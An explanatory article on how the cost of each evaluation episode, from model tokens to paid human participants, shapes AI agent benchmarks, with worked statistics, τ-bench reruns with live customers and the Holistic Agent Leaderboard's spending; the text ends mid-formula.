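# How the cost per episode shapes which AI evaluations with human participants get run

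## What one evaluation episode costs, and why the number of episodes matters

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves on chosen tasks under known conditions. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, and universities and government institutes run them to compare products or look for dangerous abilities. Some evaluations need only a list of questions and a computer, but others need people to use the system for ten minutes or for several weeks, and each extra person adds to the cost.

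The cheapest design is usually the static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with stored answers. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice chemistry question with a letter, and a short program checks it against the key. In an agent benchmark, the model acts over many steps with tools. In SWE-bench, for example, it receives a real bug report from a software project, then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it submits a fix. Other tests include a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person the first one is helping. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the simulated user might be a shopper who wants to return an air purifier. In a study with live people, a person plays that role instead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults online to play τ-bench's customers for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

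One complete run of any of these tests, from start to finish, is an episode. It may be a single question, an attempted repair, a conversation or a participant's session. The bill for a whole evaluation then has a simple form:

total cost = fixed cost + (systems compared × episodes per system × per-episode cost)

Researchers pay a fixed cost before the first episode, for task design, software, ethics approval and staff. The per-episode cost is the added cost of running one more episode. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can reason about what other agents know, gives figures for both. A language model writes the tasks at $0.74 an attempt, but automatic checks reject most attempts, so each accepted task costs $9.70. Running a model on a finished task costs between $0.002 and $0.256. Producing one task therefore costs about as much as 38 runs of the most expensive model tested,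 or nearly 5,000 runs of the cheapest. A team that reuses the tasks can avoid most of the fixed cost but still has to pay for every run.

### What goes into the price of one episode

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists $8 and $40.

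*CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that handle construction companies' finances on 40 tasks, with five runs of each. One model used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens across those 200 episodes. At the prices above, that would cost $1.14 with Luna, $91 with Fable 5.2 and $114 with Astra, or between about half a cent and 57 cents per episode. These estimates hold only if every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unlikely because some models write out long reasoning before they act, and providers bill it as output.

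Agents are expensive because, as *EarlyEval* (2026) explains, every step takes at least one model call and a task can run to dozens of steps. Each call usually also resends the history of the task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the average task takes 262.5 calls and costs $48.40. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text it has stored from an earlier call, a fortieth of the normal input price, which helps with agents because most of their input is repeated. OpenAI halves its prices for batch jobs, where the answers may arrive hours later. That discount is practical for static benchmarks but not for live chats with people.

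A simulated user adds its own model calls, which may cost more than those of the system under test. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) estimates that 228 conversations with GPT-5.4 cost $17.77 for the simulated user, $13.97 for GPT-5.4 and $1.06 for scoring, or about 14 cents a conversation in total.

Live people cost more than that, at least in short conversations. Many researchers recruit them through crowd platforms, which are paid online services that supply study participants. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour and should pay $12 or more. Prolific adds a fee of one third of that pay for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies, and some customers also owe value-added tax on the fee. Another platform has the same $8 minimum and recommends $10, according to MobLab's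 *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated*. Ten minutes at $12 an hour therefore costs $2.00 in pay and 67 cents in academic fees, or $2.67. Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants actually take, not the researcher's estimate, so a slow chatbot can also raise the cost of participants.

Some studies need several participants online at once, for instance to negotiate with each other through an AI assistant. The researcher then has to pay early arrivals for the time they spend waiting. As an illustration, five minutes of waiting adds $1.33 to the $2.67 cost. If each member of a pair has a 10% chance of leaving early, only 81% of pairs finish.

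Discarded sessions raise the price of the ones that remain. Prolific doesn't charge for participants who withdraw or run out of time, though those ruled out by a custom screening question get a small payment. A finished session can still be unusable. Zhou and colleagues tested an automatic quality filter on 51 sessions that one of them had also checked by hand. The filter passed 36, and the final dataset holds only sessions that passed. If a researcher pays for every session and keeps 36 in 51, a usable conversation costs $3.78 instead of $2.67. Conversations with simulated users can be unusable too. The best simulator in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, so a researcher who discards the rest needs more than two conversations for each one kept.

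Server time often costs little, and published figures often omit it. OpenAI rents out hosted containers, which are isolated environments where an agent can run code, for $0.03 to $1.92 per 20-minute session, depending on memory. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use websites, leaves hosting out of its costs, which range from $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks. The upper figure is $2.67 per task, which happens to be the price of ten minutes with a paid participant, so an automated test isn't always cheaper than one with people.

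The remaining cost is scoring, which is almost nothing when a stored answer key can be used. In the coding-agent runs of *WebArena-Pro*, a small judge model scored 300 tasks for under $4, whereas in *MirrorBench* (2026), which measures how humanlike simulated users sound, the judge accounts for most of the tokens. Human scoring costs more. For *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), researchers paid Prolific participants $6 each to make ten guesses about which of two replies a real person had written. The design implies 360 participants and 3,600 judgements. The total of about $2,880, which matches $6 per participant plus a one-third fee, works out at 80 cents a judgement. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated different ways of splitting a rating budget and found that reliable results on subjective questions often need more than ten raters per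 item. Ten ratings at 80 cents would cost three times as much as the ten-minute conversation they rate.

### A worked example

The following calculation is hypothetical. The ten-minute figure comes from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), who expected participants in *Lost in Simulation* to need 35 to 40 minutes for four τ-bench conversations. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations, with three people on each of 165 tasks. At $2.67 each, those conversations would cost about $1,320 for one customer-service agent. Collecting the same evidence on 31 agents, a normal number for a public ranking, would cost about $41,000, before any fixed costs, model calls or discarded sessions.

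Whether $1,320 is a lot depends on who is paying. In 2026 the University of Amsterdam invited its psychologists to propose joint studies and offered each project up to about €1,000 of Prolific time through a light review, with the platform fee already covered. That buys somewhat more than 500 ten-minute sessions, which is enough to evaluate one agent, but evaluating 31 would need a different kind of funding.

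Evaluators also need more episodes per system because AI systems give different results on different attempts, so each task has to be repeated. *CFAgentBench* reports pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds on all five independent attempts at a task. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts, but its pass^5 was only 38%. A business that wants to hand its payments over to an agent would care about the lower number, which evaluators can't measure with a single run per task. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, runs 213 scenarios five times each, then runs 90 of them three times under each of three kinds of disturbance. That makes 1,875 conversations per model, each lasting four to five minutes. At five minutes each, live callers paid the academic rate above would cost $2,500 per model.

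### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of conversations and agent B in 50%. With 20 conversations each, B could easily score higher by luck. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

The required number follows from the size of the noise. A success rate p measured over n episodes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The difference between two groups carries the noise of both, so its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). To keep false alarms to 5%, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of episodes per group:

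n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

With success near 60%, p(1 − p) is about 0.24. The table shows the cost of the result for two groups, first at $2.67 an episode and then at $300. The second figure is closer to the cost of an episode that takes hours of a skilled professional's time.

| Difference to detect | Episodes per group | Both groups at $2.67 | Both groups at $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 94 | about $500 | about $56,000 |
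| 10 points | about 376 | about $2,000 | about $226,000 |
| 5 points | about 1,505 | about $8,000 | about $903,000 |

Because the formula squares d, halving the difference to be detected quadruples the cost. At $2.67 per episode, a university group might find the extra $6,000, but at $300 the increase is more than $675,000. The formula also gives the difference that a given number of episodes can detect. With 495 conversations per agent, that is about 9 points, so two agents 3 points apart in a ranking would be hard to distinguish.

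These numbers are correct only if episodes are independent, which they often aren't. Four conversations with one participant provide less information than four conversations with four participants, because a patient person will be patient in all four. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, n rises from 376 to 489. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces n, because it removes the noise from differences in task difficulty.

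### Three ways in which cost acts

A high price can stop a study, shrink it, or lead researchers to use a cheaper substitute. These effects are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence.

The evidence that cost prevents some evaluations from being run is mostly indirect, because studies that are never run don't produce papers. *EarlyEval*, for example, puts the cost of one pass through a cheaper agent benchmark at several hundred dollars and argues that many practitioners can't afford the dozens of passes in a development cycle. This inference is plausible, but it is based on prices rather than a count of abandoned projects.

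Studies that are too small are easier to find, since published papers state their sample sizes. A team with $10,000 and a test that costs $300 an episode can afford 33 episodes, or 16 per group. By the formula, it would reliably notice only a difference of around 48 points, though the formula is rough for gaps that large. If such a study reports a significant difference, the estimate is probably too big, because with so few episodes only an exaggerated difference reaches significance. Korn and Welty describe similar cost-saving in human ratings, where most researchers use only one to five raters per item. Part of their remedy costs nothing extra, because it only changes how the ratings are split between items and raters. They found that about 1,000 ratings can give reproducible results if the split suits the measure, and that a bad split can make results unreliable even on a larger budget.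 *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns of a similar risk in running only some of the tasks, which can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks.

The substitute is the most tempting of the three. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) compares an automated run of 108 test conversations, at $0.17, with an estimated $1,080 for two human evaluators at $20 an hour. The $0.17 covers only the simulated user and the judge, but the gap remains very large even after adding the chat agent's own model calls. Safety can also be a motive, since trying out an unsafe chatbot on people in crisis would be unacceptable at any budget. *VERA-MH* (2026) uses simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal, at around $220 per provider.

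How much a substitute really saves depends on how often it is wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked this out for a cheap rater, such as a model, combined with an expensive one, such as a person. The cheap rater scores everything, the expensive one scores a random share, and the researcher uses the disagreements to correct the average. When that share is the same for every item, its best value is

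share = √[(c/C) × E/(V − E)]

where c and C are the prices of a cheap and an expensive rating, E is the cheap rater's mean squared error and V is the variance of the expensive ratings. If E exceeds V × C/(C + c), the cheap rater is no help and the researcher should pay for the expensive one every time.

The saving shrinks quickly as the model disagrees with people more often. Suppose a human yes-or-no rating costs 80 cents, a model's rating costs one cent, and 60% of the human ratings are positive, so that V, the variance of the human ratings, is 0.24. If the model disagrees with people 10% of the time, the cost of reaching a given precision is lowest when people rate about 9% of the items. That cost is just under half less than with human ratings alone, even though the model is 80 times cheaper. With 20% disagreement the saving is about 8%, and above roughly 24% there is none. The same reasoning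 applies if the cheap measurement is a task's outcome with a simulated customer and the expensive one is its outcome with a live customer. The saving then depends on how often the two outcomes agree, which a researcher can only learn by paying for some live conversations.

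## Simulated customers in place of real ones: τ-bench and its reruns with people

In early 2026, two research groups paid to rerun τ-bench with people as the customers. They found errors in the simulated customers, and one also found a problem with how τ-bench decides whether an agent has succeeded.

### How a τ-bench conversation works

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe a test they built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each starting with an instruction that only the simulated customer can see. In one task, the model playing the customer is told that it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the store allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.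 She is in debt, sad and very brief. The researchers worded each instruction so that only one outcome is correct under the company's rules, which in this task is returning the bottle.

The agent has to find all this out by asking. It has a policy document with the store's rules, such as that customers can exchange an order only after delivery. It has 15 tools, small programs that mostly look up or change records in a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. It can take at most 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

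A scoring program then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the store's rules, and still score 1.

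To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance of k successes in k attempts, which *CFAgentBench* later used with k = 5. They averaged it over the tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With four successes in five attempts, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. (Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, which is a little too high on average.) OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agent they tested, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and very poor on others.

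### What the simulated customer saved

Yao and colleagues defended the design mainly for its consistency. A language model can play Mei Davis eight times in slightly different words, as pass^8 requires, whereas a person who has done the task once already knows how it goes. The researchers also wanted to avoid human judges. Because agents can reach the same result by many routes, an evaluator would often need customers to judge whether the problem was solved and experts to judge whether the agent followed the rules. The database comparison replaces both with a fast, deterministic check.

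In exchange, the tasks took more work to write. The researchers ran each retail task at least 40 times with an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, partly to find ambiguous instructions. That makes at least 4,600 conversations, which would cost about $2,800 at the price they reported for GPT-4o.

That price was 38 cents per retail conversation for the GPT-4o agent and 23 cents for the GPT-4 customer, or 61 cents together. Input made up 96% of the agent's bill, mainly because of the long policy and tool descriptions. The paper says one attempt at every task costs around $200, but 115 conversations at 61 cents cost $70. Three attempts per task, the minimum for the main results, would cost $210, so the $200 figure may be for three attempts.

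The simulated customer saved a modest amount of money. Replacing the 23-cent customer with a participant who costs $2.67 per episode raises the cost of one attempt at each retail task from about $70 to about $350, and the cost of the eight attempts needed for pass^8 from about $560 to about $2,800. Many university groups could afford that for one agent. Yet the two reruns with people appeared about a year and a half after τ-bench, and Seshadri and colleagues wrote that earlier work had overlooked such validation in agent benchmarks. Participant pay alone is a weak explanation for the delay, but a study with people also has higher fixed costs.

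The developers checked the simulated customer for mistakes. In the conference version, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of running it on the airline tasks. They read 50 failed conversations for each and attributed only 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated customer. But they read only failures, so they couldn't find any conversations in which the agent succeeded because the customer was unusually helpful. And they were checking for errors and invented details, but a simulated customer can avoid both and still behave unlike a person.

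### The same tasks with people

Seshadri and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, and the AI company Cohere, kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Before recruiting anyone, they changed only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about 3 points, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, a comparison of two agents is more reliable if both have talked to the same simulated customer.

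For the part with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty. They ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each candidate task, then picked three tasks at each success level, from zero to five successes. They also removed names and hints about personality from the instructions. Around 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each. At $2.67 a conversation, that would cost about $3,700.

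The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants. With simulated customers its success rate on the same 18 tasks was 50.0%, which follows from the way the researchers picked them. A difference of 5 points looks harmless, but overestimates on some tasks can cancel underestimates on others. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a calibration error, which averages the size of the gaps and ignores their direction:

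calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

Two of the six levels illustrate the calibration error. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with 39.0% of US participants. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, so the calibration error is 25.9 points if the two levels are weighted equally. The average success rates, 30.0% with simulated customers and 34.9% with people, differ by only 4.9 points. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

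Even a perfect simulator would have shown some error with only five runs, since an agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five about a third of the time. Some tasks in the lowest group were probably there through bad luck, which makes the 30.8-point gap look larger than it is. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Some of those moves may be due to the instruction and some to chance.

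The errors also varied between groups. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded with 50.6% of SAE speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Because race and dialect coincide in this sample, the results don't show whether the agent had trouble with the dialect or with something else that differed between the groups. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not have shown the gap. Differences between the countries were small enough that they could be due to chance.

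Zhou and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, used all 165 tasks and a newer agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, and its highest rate was 77.8%. The sampling error of the human figure is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, but this gap overstates the typical difference because it uses the highest rate among 31 simulators.

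In one example, a participant who had to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same shopper in full, polite sentences and finished in three. Across the study, 29% of people's messages had fewer than three words, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also gave more information at the start and rarely got angry, so the agent had less to work out.

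| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail tasks, balanced by difficulty | all 165 retail and airline tasks |
| People | about 340, in four countries | 451, in the United States |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% | up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error | 15.1 points (US participants) | 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer |

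Only the comparisons within each study, where people and models did the same tasks with the same agent, are informative about simulated customers. The difference between 45.2% and 63.6% isn't evidence of progress or of easier participants, because the agents were different and Seshadri and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which GPT-4o always failed. The calibration errors aren't comparable either, because Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into five levels by the agent's average success across all the simulators, which is much less sensitive to a few unlucky runs.

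Zhou and colleagues also report a result more favorable to simulated customers. They collected their human conversations in three batches, and the calibration error between batches was 8.1 points. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points, so it predicted how often the agent succeeds at each level of difficulty almost as well as another group of people did. The newer GPT-5.1 had an error of 17.2 points, so a better model does not necessarily simulate customers more accurately.

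### Doubts about the score itself

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. They were therefore about as likely to report success when the benchmark recorded a failure as when it recorded a success. Their judgments differed from the benchmark's scores in at least 230 of the 495 conversations, or nearly half.

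The participants weren't necessarily right. A shopper who reads that a refund is on its way will probably report success even if the agent has sent the money to the wrong card, and the database check exists to catch such errors. But the check accepts only one final state, so it might fail an agent that solves the problem in a way the task's writer didn't think of. Later audits also found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench. A company would want both measures, the participants' answers for satisfaction and the database check for correct records.

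The success rates with human participants may also be too low as estimates for real customers, even if they are right for paid participants. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was at fault. With people, they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated customers, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. The participants were acting out someone else's shopping from a written instruction, and could easily forget a detail such as that the lamp had to be the cheapest one. Customers spending their own money would be less likely to forget. The 40.0% is also ten times the highest share that Yao and colleagues found, although Yao and colleagues used different tasks and may have had a stricter idea of what counts as the customer's fault.

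### What simulated customers are still good for

Simulated customers are still useful for development. A developer who has changed one line of an agent's instructions wants to know by the next morning whether anything broke, and testing with the same imperfect customer every night is better for this than testing with a new group of people each time. Zhou and colleagues also defend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. They recommend using simulated customers to compare many agents, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. About $250 of human conversations per agent would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points, but not one of 5.

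A repeatable test also needs a simulated customer that follows its instructions, which is different from being lifelike. *UserProxyBench* (2026) uses τ-bench tasks to score simulated customers only on how well they follow instructions. The most common type of customer error it reports hardly shows in the agent's score, so a developer could easily overlook it.

Making the simulated customer more lifelike has proved difficult. Asking it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their own findings with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated customer's habits moved closer to people's, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. A larger model does not solve the problem either. In *Learning User Simulators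 with Turing Rewards*, before any special training, GPT-5 was not much better at imitating users than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that learning from human conversations gave better results. The method searches for programs that write personas, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful elder, and adds these personas to the simulated customer's instructions. It measures 19 features of the customer's messages, such as length and how often the customer pushes back, and keeps the programs whose customers look most like people and cover the widest range of human behaviour. For the retail and airline tasks, the researchers reused the 495 human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, so they did not have to pay for new ones. For a coding benchmark, they used 1,449 existing conversations between developers and AI agents.

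Judges then labelled the new simulated retail customers human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. The test was small, with 16 judges and 87 conversations. It measured whether the customers' writing seemed human, but not whether agents succeed with them as often as with real people.

The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with the new customers and another only on conversations with the standard ones. In 239 chats with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the second 29.5%. If each agent had about half of the chats, the 7-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, and reliably detecting it would take around 730 chats per agent. An analysis that compared the agents task by task found a larger effect, a doubling of the odds of success. The result is encouraging, but the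 part of the study with live people was too small.

Other projects have used human data on a similar scale or smaller. SimulatorArena (2025), which covers mathematics tutoring and writing, used 909 conversations, according to Zhou and colleagues' survey of related work. Its simulated users matched human evaluations better when they had a profile of the person to imitate. For VISTA (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, two graduate students rated the messages in 150 conversations for each use case. Those ratings are enough to identify unnatural messages, but not to check whether an agent's success rate is right.

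### Correcting simulated results with a few human ones

A researcher can also leave the simulator unchanged and correct its results with a small human sample, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for model ratings. Two 2026 papers on model judges describe other methods that could also be applied to simulated customers.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a system fails when the judge makes mistakes. Let T be the share of real failures that the judge flags and F the share of successes that it flags by mistake. Then

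share flagged = F + (T − F) × failure rate

If T is 90%, F is 10% and the judge flags 26% of the answers, the true failure rate is 20%. Human labels provide estimates of T and F, but these are unreliable when the labels are few, so Shen and colleagues keep both rates within a range that the labels make plausible. The best version of their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and it helped most when human labels were scarce. No such method can help much if T and F are nearly equal, because the flags then carry almost no information about failures. The τ-bench score comes close to this case if the researcher wants to predict the participants' own judgement.

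How many human results are enough? Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for the variance of such a mixed estimate. Solved for the number of human ratings n, it becomes

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

where N is the number of cheap ratings, n* is the number of human ratings that would be enough without any help, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the cheap ones predict. In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings can manage with 65 if it also has 2,000 model ratings and R² is 0.7. More model ratings bring n down only towards a floor of n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If the model predicts people well on some kinds of item and badly on others, the researcher can save a little more by moving human ratings to the kinds it predicts badly.

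For simulated customers, R² is probably much lower than 0.7. The averages that Seshadri and colleagues published are consistent with success rates among US participants of roughly 31%, 20%, 40%, 39%, 61% and 81% at the six difficulty levels. If those rates are about right, a task's simulated success rate predicts only 16% of the variation in whether a conversation with a person succeeds (an R² of 0.16). The same 2,000 simulated conversations would then reduce the human ones from 200 to 171. At $2.67 each, the 29 saved conversations are worth $77, so the simulated ones would have to cost less than 4 cents apiece to be worth running for this purpose, and in 2024 they cost 61 cents. Cheaper models could bring the price below 4 cents, but the simulation would still mostly show which tasks are hard, and a researcher can allow for that by giving every task to the same number of people.

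## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: when automated tests become expensive

An evaluation with no human participants can still cost tens of thousands of dollars. The best-documented example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents led by a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 episodes with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, for about $40,000. That averages $1.84 an episode, which is less than the $2.67 for ten minutes with a paid participant but three times what Yao and colleagues paid for a τ-bench conversation with a simulated customer.

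The average hides a wide range. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tabulated the leaderboard's costs per run, where a run is one agent's attempt at every task in a benchmark. Six of the benchmarks give an idea of the spread:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Median cost per run | Range of cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | serve simulated airline customers | 50 | $22 | $0.01 to $3.61 |
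| USACO | solve competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | under $0.01 to $0.90 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduce the results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $0.05 to $11.33 |
| GAIA | answer complex questions by searching the web | 165 | $140 | $0.05 to $17.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | repair real software bugs | 50 | $163 | $0.08 to $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web | complete tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $0.02 to $5.37 |

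### Where the money goes

The price of the model explains much of the spread in cost within a benchmark. When the team ran its tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a million output tokens cost $75 with Opus and 40 cents with Flash. The same conversation would have cost at least 150 times as much with Opus. Cost also depends on how many tokens an agent uses. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the two cost about the same on coding tasks because Astra used a third as many tokens.

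Much of that usage depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. It determines how much text or how many screenshots go into each call, and how many calls the agent makes before stopping. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which presents the views of the EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes shared evaluation records, cites a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold. Evaluators can also set a token budget for reasoning, but the "high" setting means 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models in HAL's software and an undisclosed number for OpenAI's.

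Hard tasks cost more because agents keep inspecting files, changing code and rerunning tests. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reanalyzed HAL's records of SWE-bench Verified Mini. Attempts at the 20 tasks that agents solved less than 30% of the time cost an average of $4.38 each, compared with $2.59 for the 27 tasks of medium difficulty.

Some of the published costs are too high. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated them from the token records with the formula

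cost = (I − R − W)pᵢ + R pᵣ + W p𝑤 + O pₒ

where I is all the input, R is the part read from a cache of earlier calls, W is the part newly written to that cache, O is the output, and each p is the matching price. Suppose a call to Claude Fable 5 has 100,000 input tokens, 90,000 of them from the cache, and 2,000 output tokens. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output per million tokens, it costs 29 cents. An evaluator who ignores the cache would record $1.10.

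For the typical HAL run, the published cost matches the recalculated one, but two runs are listed at 10 and 12 times their recalculated cost, apparently because the records count cached tokens twice. Another 16 runs, of OpenAI's o3, are listed at the model's original price, which OpenAI later cut by 80%. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge charging full price for cached text in one scaffold. The $40,000 may therefore be somewhat more than the team actually paid.

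### Paying more for the same accuracy

On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold completed 40% for $1,577. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, the comparison doesn't show which caused the ninefold difference in cost. The 2-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, since two equally good agents with 300 tasks each would typically differ by about 4 points.

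The cost gap is even larger on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, o3 with tools cost $111.11 and the smaller o4-mini without tools cost $1.74, and both solved six of the 65 problems (9.2%). If the $111.11 is based on o3's original price, the same run would cost about $22 at the later price, still about 13 times as much as o4-mini. But both agents solved so few problems that SciCode doesn't reveal much about which is better.

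More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. In their abstract, they describe this more strongly, as reasoning reducing accuracy in most runs. Each setting was run only once, so some of these results are probably noise, but they give little reason to pay for the highest setting by default.

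The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it estimated that the run would cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project. It ran the cheaper Sonnet 4 instead. This is unusually direct evidence that price can stop an evaluation. Anthropic also capped spending by default at $5,000 a month, even for its largest customers, and bigger evaluations needed special approval. The team lost about $1,000 more on τ-bench runs that it had to discard because the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test.

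### Why repeating the tests is so expensive

Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each agent once per task, citing cost. Hugging Face estimates that running each agent eight times per task, the number Yao and colleagues needed for pass^8, would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Whether the extra $280,000 is well spent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the aim is to find out how consistent an agent is, there is no substitute for repeating tasks. If the aim is a more accurate average score, repetition helps less than one might expect, because 50 tasks remain a small sample of everything the agent might be asked to do. For n tasks with r attempts at each,

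variance of the score = (B + W/r) / n

where B is the variance in the agent's chance of success between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. As an illustration, take an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, and suppose B and W are both 0.12. One attempt at each of 50 tasks gives a standard error of 6.9 points. Eight attempts at each bring it down only to 5.2, whereas one attempt at each of 400 different tasks would bring it down to 2.4 for the same number of episodes. The calculation leaves out the cost of writing 350 more tasks. Repetition is more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, where B matters less.

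Srinivasan and Menzies calculated how little some of HAL's comparisons can establish with single runs. Their test uses only the tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails. If there are m of these and the same agent wins them all, the probability of such a one-sided result between equally good agents is

p = 2 × (1/2)^m

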